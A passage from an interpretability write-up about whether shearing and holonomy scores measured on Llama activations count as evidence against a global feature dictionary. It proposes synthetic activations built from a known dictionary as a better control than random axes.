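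Some of the measured shearing could also come from the curvature of a smooth surface. The median shearing fell from 0.22–0.25 with 64 clusters to about 0.19 with 256, as would be expected on such a surface, where smaller patches agree better. *A Gauge Theory of Superposition* warns that holonomy doesn't prove anything about the topology of an underlying continuous shape.

Artificial activations built from a known global dictionary, with realistic noise and the same clustering, would be a more informative control than random axes. If these also gave a shearing of about 0.20 and a holonomy of about 0.55, the scores from Llama would not be evidence against a global dictionary.
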